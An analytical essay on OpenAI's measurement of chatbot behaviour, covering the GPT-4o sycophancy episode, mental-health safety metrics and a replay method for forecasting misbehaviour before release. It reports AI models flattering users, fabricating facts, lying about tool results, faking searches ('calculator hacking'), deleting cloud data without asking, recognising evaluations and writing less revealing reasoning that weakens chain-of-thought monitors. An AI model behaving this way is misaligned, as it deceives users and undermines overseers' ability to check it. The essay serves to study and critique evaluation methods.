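The trial was also a weak check because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. Ratings from new users are held-out data for testing predictions of approval, but if the training ratings favored flattery, the new ones would too.

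An experiment at Stanford University, described in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, shows that users can approve of chatbot replies that don't serve their interests. More than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had modified to be less agreeable. People who received sycophantic replies felt more justified in their actions and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated those replies more highly and trusted the chatbots more.

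OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when users come to regret following bad advice, but would not help when they grow dependent on the chatbot and stay satisfied with it.

### Several possible causes

The April update resembles the experiments on reward model overoptimisation, but it is not a proven case of a reward model failing on unfamiliar replies. In those experiments, the reward model gave high scores to replies that scored low on the true measure. In the ChatGPT trial, users did like the new replies, so a reward model trained on their ratings may have predicted their approval correctly. If so, the mistake was choosing approval as the target.

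In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions with one change removed at a time and have experts grade their replies, but neither of its accounts reports such a test.

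Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The company has since promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, even when the trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

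### The October update, measured three ways

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three sets of results.

| | Production traffic | Hard tests | Clinicians' ratings |
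|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o |
| Conversations | Real use | More than 1,000 per area, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies | Challenging conversations |
| Grader | Not stated | Language models | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer non-compliant replies | 27% compliant before, 92% after | 39% fewer undesired replies (n = 677) |
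| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% before, 91% after | 52% fewer (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% before, 97% after | 42% fewer (n = 507) |

The production figures come closest to what users experienced, but they don't isolate the new model's effect. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to both the new model and additional safeguards. The conversations may also have changed between August and October.

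The figures also depend on which conversations OpenAI's system detected. OpenAI says that detecting such rare conversations involves a trade-off between missing real cases and flagging harmless ones. Suppose the system finds half of the relevant conversations, and bad replies fall by 65% in those but stay the same in the other half. If bad replies were equally common in both halves at the start, they fall by only about 33% overall.

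Three former US consumer protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), object that OpenAI does not describe its method in detail or explain why it chose these areas over others, such as substance abuse. They also question how independent the clinicians were.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the hard tests were built around cases its existing models handled badly. This favours a new model. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of all prompts, and half of each model's failures are shared with the other. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 50%, even though they are equally good overall. The jump from 27% to 92% is too large to dismiss, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

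The addendum also gives two scores for self-harm. Compliance rose from 87% to 93% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 81% to 89% when they asked for instructions. These scores differ from the 77% and 91% in the blog post, which seem to come from a different test.

### Why the percentages cannot be subtracted

The clinicians' 39% reduction is measured from GPT-4o and the 65% reduction for production traffic from the August GPT-5, so the 26-point gap need not mean that automated grading exaggerated the improvement. Suppose one group of clinicians graded three models on the same conversations and found undesired replies 40% of the time from GPT-4o, 70% from the August GPT-5 and 24.5% from the October GPT-5. The October model's rate would be 39% lower than GPT-4o's and 65% lower than the August model's, without any grader error.

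The same figures could also arise if GPT-4o and the August model were equally bad and the automated grader scored the October model too favorably. So could a different mix of conversations or a different definition of a bad reply. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The hard-test results are in different units from the production-traffic results. For psychosis and mania, the rise from 27% to 92% on the hard tests is 65 percentage points, which matches the 65% for production traffic only by coincidence. In the unit used for production traffic, the failure rate on the hard tests fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance.

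### What the clinicians' ratings support

Of the figures published in the October report, only the clinicians' ratings clearly do not depend on an automated grader. They indicate that the updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in challenging conversations in all three areas. The headline figure of 65% to 80% compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version instead, and the ratings are not evidence that it was better than that version.

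The precision of these figures depends on numbers that OpenAI left out. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and the clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800" replies, so each sample probably includes replies from both models. If half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania came from each model, and clinicians found 40% of GPT-4o's replies undesired, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% fall would run from 23% to 51%. With the same split but only 10% of GPT-4o's replies undesired, the interval would run from a 64% fall to a 3% rise.

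OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each called 30% of replies undesired at random, they would agree 58% of the time.

Random disagreement makes an improvement look smaller. If every reply has a right answer and clinicians miss it by chance, an agreement rate of 74% means that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time. A true fall in undesired replies from 36% to 13% (a 64% reduction) would then appear as a fall from 40% to 24% (a 40% reduction). Random mistakes alone could therefore account for a gap as large as the one between 65% and 39%.

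### Psychiatrists with different standards

The disagreement may not be random, however. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented mental health messages. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies, and the psychiatrists did not know which model had written which. After training together for 90 minutes, they rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

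The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It was between 0.09 and 0.30 for the eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. Agreement was worst on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for this, including 96% of the replies that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

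In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they rated a reply highly only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied with replies that did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging their ratings produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

The paper also emphasises that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous topics. The difference is statistically significant but small. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 points for replies about attention disorders. The paper first defines 5 as the best rating for every quality, but then treats high scores on the two harm ratings as meaning more harm, so its description of one psychiatrist as consistently strict is uncertain.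 With only three raters, the study shows that experts can disagree in this way but not how common each standard is.

If OpenAI's clinicians differed in the same way, the 39% to 52% improvement would depend partly on who was on the panel. A clinician who fails nearly every reply on principle will record almost no improvement, even if the model gets much better. And if stricter clinicians graded a larger share of GPT-4o's replies than of the updated model's, the update would look better than it was. Having the same clinicians grade both models without knowing which is which would prevent the second problem, but OpenAI does not report whether it did so.

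### What a matched sample would have added

OpenAI could have settled much of this by drawing one set of conversations, having GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 reply to each, and giving all the replies to both the clinicians and the automated grader. Every figure would then use the same baseline, conversations and definition of a bad reply. The average difference between the clinicians' and the grader's scores for each version would show whether the grader scored the new version more leniently.

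This would not take many more ratings than OpenAI collected. Suppose the grader and a clinician disagree on a fifth of replies, about equally often in each direction. With 500 replies from each version of GPT-5, the difference in average residual would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to check even the smallest of the three reported gains, 14 points on self-harm. Covering all three areas would take 3,000 ratings, compared with the 1,814 replies that clinicians reviewed. Including GPT-4o would add another 1,500.

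*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared human and automated ratings of other models, using ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations. The human rating took between 80 and 170 hours. The language models used as judges broadly tracked the human ratings but gave systematically higher scores. Researchers would need human labels for both models in a comparison to tell whether such inflation cancels out.

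A matched sample would still cover only the conversations that OpenAI knew how to find, and it would inherit the clinicians' disagreements.

### Later measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5, and several differ from the earlier ones.

| Hard test | August model, October report | October model, October report | August model, November report | October model, November report |
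|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Intention to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

The improvement in conversations where users expressed an intention to self-harm disappeared. For emotional reliance, the gain shrank from 47 to 30 percentage points, although the failure rate still fell by about 95%. OpenAI does not explain these differences in this document. It had warned in October that the tests might change, so the test conversations or the grader may be different. Willison complains that the company gives almost no detail about what the tests contain.

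The November document also compares hard tests with live trials of GPT-5.1 Instant, the successor model. On mental health, the model scored 88.3% on the hard test, against its predecessor's 94.4%, while the live trial showed a slight improvement with low statistical confidence. On emotional reliance, both the test and the trial showed a decline, though confidence in the trial result was again low. OpenAI notes that the hard tests mostly use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly.

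Live trials are imprecise here because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with 10 million messages per model would include about 1,000 such messages for each. If the old model replied badly to 5% of them and the new model to 4%, the counts would be 50 and 40. The difference of 10 is about one standard error.

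The two kinds of evidence conflicted again in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that compliance on self-harm fell from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 89.5%, but the company saw no increase in bad replies during live testing and said it would investigate the disparity. It also introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can differ between models. On these tests, the self-harm score fell only from 92.0% to 91.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with the old ones because the new tests count every reply in the conversation instead of only the last.

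OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so the improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 2% to 3%.

Platformer had hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced the simulated conversations but gave no new figures for production traffic, and neither did the March and May documents. Adler had warned about relying on such disclosures, arguing in a passage that Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

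Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, although OpenAI estimated that it was over 95% reliable in the company's own tests of long conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but the model still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

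## Replaying past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's October 2025 figures for a single update came from different baselines, conversations and graders. The replay method from the start of this account, which the company published in June 2026, uses the same graders throughout. Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation, and three of them described a first version on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. After the candidate model writes its replies, an automated audit searches them for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important new kinds and freeze the graders' instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast, which they compare with the share that the same grader flags in real traffic after release.

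Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Of the 20 categories on the list, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The grader for each category is GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions, and it judges only the last reply. Every rate below is the share of replies that a grader flagged, rightly or wrongly.

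Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard test suites. Replay results should therefore be less distorted by models behaving better when they recognise a test.

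### What OpenAI registered, and when

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, along with three hypotheses. The first was that replay would predict the new model's rates better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The second was that replay would also predict them better than estimates from the hard tests in OpenAI's system cards, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

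After the release, the researchers made the replay environment more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these forecasts.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. One was a programming error in the estimates from the hard tests. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

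| Forecasts | Categories where replay beat the previous model's rate | p-value | Categories where replay beat the hard tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, after both corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

No row supports the first hypothesis. The second meets the usual 0.05 threshold in the last row, but Williams and colleagues say nobody should call this result confirmatory, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before release, those of 6 March, support neither hypothesis.

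The hard tests were also a weak baseline. The researchers converted test scores into forecasts by fitting a two-parameter line to only three earlier models in each category. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts on non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. This category and two others, sexual content and extremism, account for nearly all of replay's advantage.

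### Whether a rate will rise or fall

Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues made 27 comparisons, covering nine categories of disallowed content in each of three launches. In 13 of them, the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these, while the hard tests did so in 7.

Three of the hard tests' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay got 9 of 10 predictions right and the hard tests got 7 of 10. Replay's successes on extremism are fragile. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which would be a difference of about one flagged reply if each figure came from about 200,000 replies.

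Nine of the 13 comparisons come from launches the researchers analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the only launch with blind forecasts, replay and the hard tests each predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 9 categories. But replay was right about all four large changes, and the hard tests about only two. Among the 14 smaller changes across all launches, replay was right 8 times and the hard tests 9 times.

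### Forecasting the rate itself

Across the 20 categories and three launches, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate highly, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

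OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues emphasise that replay predicted better than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It did so in only 3 of the 9 others. Splitting the categories this way favours replay, because using the previous model's rate means predicting no change, which is bound to do badly in the categories that changed most. The split also can't be used before a release, when nobody knows which categories those will be.

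The test of the first hypothesis used a different measure of error. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the loss is

$$L(p)=-\left[\frac KN\log p+\Big(1-\frac KN\Big)\log(1-p)\right].$$

The loss is smallest when the forecast equals the measured rate, and it gives more weight to common misbehaviour, so the overall result depended on a few common categories. Underestimating the rate of fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 added more to the loss than underestimating a rarer behaviour by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had a lower average loss than the previous model's rates. If lying about tools, replay's best category, had been left out instead, its average loss would have exceeded that of the previous model's rates by much more than it did.

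### Forecast improvements that reversed

Some forecasts pointed the wrong way. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harmful replies on mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
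| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. A developer who trusted the forecasts would have expected GPT-5.4 to do this far less often than GPT-5.2 and to fabricate facts half as often, but both rates rose. The copying error had hidden the wrong forecast for fabricated facts, because 127.2 looked like a correctly predicted rise from the mistaken GPT-5.2 figure of 74.

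Replay predicted that the rate of lying about tools, which covers misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, would triple. The measured rate was within 5% of the forecast.

Replay predicted that 11 of the 20 categories would improve on GPT-5.2's measured rates and 9 would get worse. Five of the 11 categories predicted to improve got worse instead, while 8 of the 9 predicted to get worse did. The predicted rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine categories, and it was too low in all nine. These counts come from one launch, so the pattern may not hold for later ones, but it suggests taking a predicted rise more seriously than a predicted fall.

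Even forecasts of large changes sometimes got the direction wrong. In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of those categories were forecast to improve but got worse.

Part of the problem is that GPT-5.2's rate comes from the live product while GPT-5.4's forecast comes from a replay, so anything that makes misbehaviour rarer in replays looks like an improvement in the new model. Replaying both models on the same prompts removes this bias if it affects both equally.

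### Separating the environment from the prompts

Replaying a model on conversations from its own deployment, as mentioned earlier, separates errors caused by the environment from those caused by older prompts. For GPT-5.4, let $r(5.4)$ be the rate measured in service, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and $r(5.4\to5.2)$ the forecast, for which it replayed GPT-5.2's. Then

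$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the environment error, and the second is the prompt error.

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. They had expected the prompts to matter more. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the production software, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also requires a browser tool, so its rate probably depends heavily on how faithfully the replay reproduces that tool.

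The two factors can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older prompts double it, the forecast will be right, but the next one may not be. A developer therefore learns more from measuring the two errors separately than from a single accurate forecast.

Prompts may matter more than the decomposition suggests, because rates also drift while a model is deployed. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed between successive models. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' prompts are not the only possible cause. Williams and colleagues drew their prompts from a long period but now think the most recent traffic would work better.

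### Simulating the tools

Coding agents are much harder to replay realistically because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems. The original systems have changed since the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then given a real and a simulated run in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none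 of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds while also strengthening the judge, so 49.5% may be optimistic. In two later tests with newer models, the judge picked the simulated run about 42% of the time, but the judge was also a newer model and may have been better at spotting simulations.

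Access to the original run helps most when the candidate makes the same tool calls as the old model. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the candidate takes a different path, which is when a developer most needs accurate results. Realistic tool results matter only because they help a replay estimate rates of misaligned behaviour accurately. OpenAI tested this more directly by comparing the rates themselves, and reports that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks gave rates just about within the error bars of the real ones.

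### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

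Errors differ greatly between ordinary chat and work that involves tools, which the average does not show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed WildChat with five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so these conversations include few situations in which an agent could mislead anyone about its work.

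Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with a GPT-5.4 judge deciding whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the results agreed closely with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with an older judge and found almost no change, but that judge was also an OpenAI model, so the check would miss a preference that both judges share.

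### How rare a failure replay can find

The 0.003% in the third hypothesis comes from a calculation about the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the overall chance of missing one below 5%, each must have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The limit is therefore the smallest rate $\theta$ for which

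$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10\big]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

With $N$ at about 700,000, $\theta$ is 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the hypothesis predicted. But this assumes that the audit would notice anything that appears ten times. The evidence for that assumption is that a replay of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was unusually common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would notice subtler behaviours.

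OpenAI does not expect the method to measure known kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A million replays would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such rare failures, but new abilities could also cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

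### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 traffic and describes the method as "still experimental". The next card should have compared these forecasts with outcomes, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company had changed the replay system too much in the meantime for a fair comparison. OpenAI promises to prioritize such comparisons.

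In April, OpenAI forecast that graders would flag about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies for harassment. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Using its July system, OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop must come from changes in how it measures harassment.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the same conversations with both the new model and GPT-5.5, which avoids comparing replays with live traffic. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies on mental health. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so ten categories with no real changes would produce about one apparent change on average.

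OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to measure the environment error. The median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and most of the errors were consistent with chance. For misaligned behaviour the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance. The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 had also been close to zero.

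One later forecast did come true. In replays of internal coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar-sized increase when it monitored employees' real use of the model.

### The same grader on both sides

The main limitation of these results is that the same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes. The total error of a forecast is the product of two parts:

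$$\frac{\text{forecast rate}}{\text{true rate}}=\frac{\text{forecast rate}}{\text{measured rate}}\times\frac{\text{measured rate}}{\text{true rate}}.$$

The check after release tests whether replay can predict the grader's results on the live product, but not whether those results are correct.

In the earlier example, the measured rate fell from 2.09% to 1.49% without any real improvement. A perfect replay would forecast 1.49% for the candidate, and the same classifier would then measure 1.49% after deployment. The developer would therefore seem to have confirmed a forecast 29% improvement.

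Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but the paper gives no error rates for the 20 categories. If a grader wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000, it would report 10 cases per 100,000 even if there were none. That is higher than the measured rate for self-harm, mental health or extremism.

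The closest published test against human labels used a related set of judges. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) compared language models' ratings of the severity of misbehaviour in conversations with human experts' ratings. GPT-5 agreed with the experts better than two older models did. However, the test contained far more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does, so it provides little evidence about false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

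The same work describes failures that a grader may miss if it reads only the reply. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. The mistake was clear only after the user ran the code and complained. A replayed reply has no user response after it, and the graders that measured the outcomes for GPT-5.4 also judged each reply without one. Conversations in which users became unhappier were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models, so user reactions could help a developer check the graders after release.

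OpenAI's own documents give reasons to doubt some of these measurements. In the GPT-5.5 card, replays showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI believed that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms, and more of them for one model than the other. The GPT-5.6 card describes the grader for this category as known to have lower precision. The rise in GPT-5.4's measured rate, from 267.7 to 322.3, may therefore be partly or wholly due to grader error. The forecast was wrong about the measured rate, but it remains uncertain whether GPT-5.4 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.2.

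Graders also change over time. When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5 with its successors on the hard tests, they had to recompute GPT-5's scores because OpenAI had revised the graders since publishing the original scores. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on the hard test for hate, according to its system card, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

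### Graders that read the model's reasoning

When grading for misaligned behaviour, the graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Some categories are defined partly by this reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model did not believe what it wrote. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar small increase overall, but their error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

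Relying on written reasoning creates a problem if a new model writes less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes almost none, and that what it does write is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Graders did worse on Astra whether they saw only the reasoning or both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

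The same system card uses graders of this kind to compare the two models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 30% to 70%. This interval accounts for chance, but not for any difference in how well the monitor detects each model's misbehaviour. Assuming no false alarms, two equally misaligned models would produce the same counts if the monitor's detection rate for Astra's serious misbehaviour were 47% of its rate for Sol's.

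OpenAI tested its coding monitor on real transcripts before releasing GPT-5.5. On 21 transcripts that people had labelled serious, the monitor was right 97.6% of the time. But when the researchers removed a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious examples of that type as serious. The test also predates Astra, so it can't show how well the monitor works on a model that reveals less in its reasoning.

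Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, OpenAI identified those tasks by reading the models' reasoning, so this check would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

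Other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. Graders that saw only actions, without any reasoning, did better on Astra than on Sol, and OpenAI says that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning. Scoring both models' 54,218 runs with such a grader would show whether the fall depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Experts could then label a sample of runs from each model to estimate the remaining errors. They would need a stratified sample, because 1,000 randomly chosen Astra runs would contain less than one flagged case of serious misbehaviour on average.
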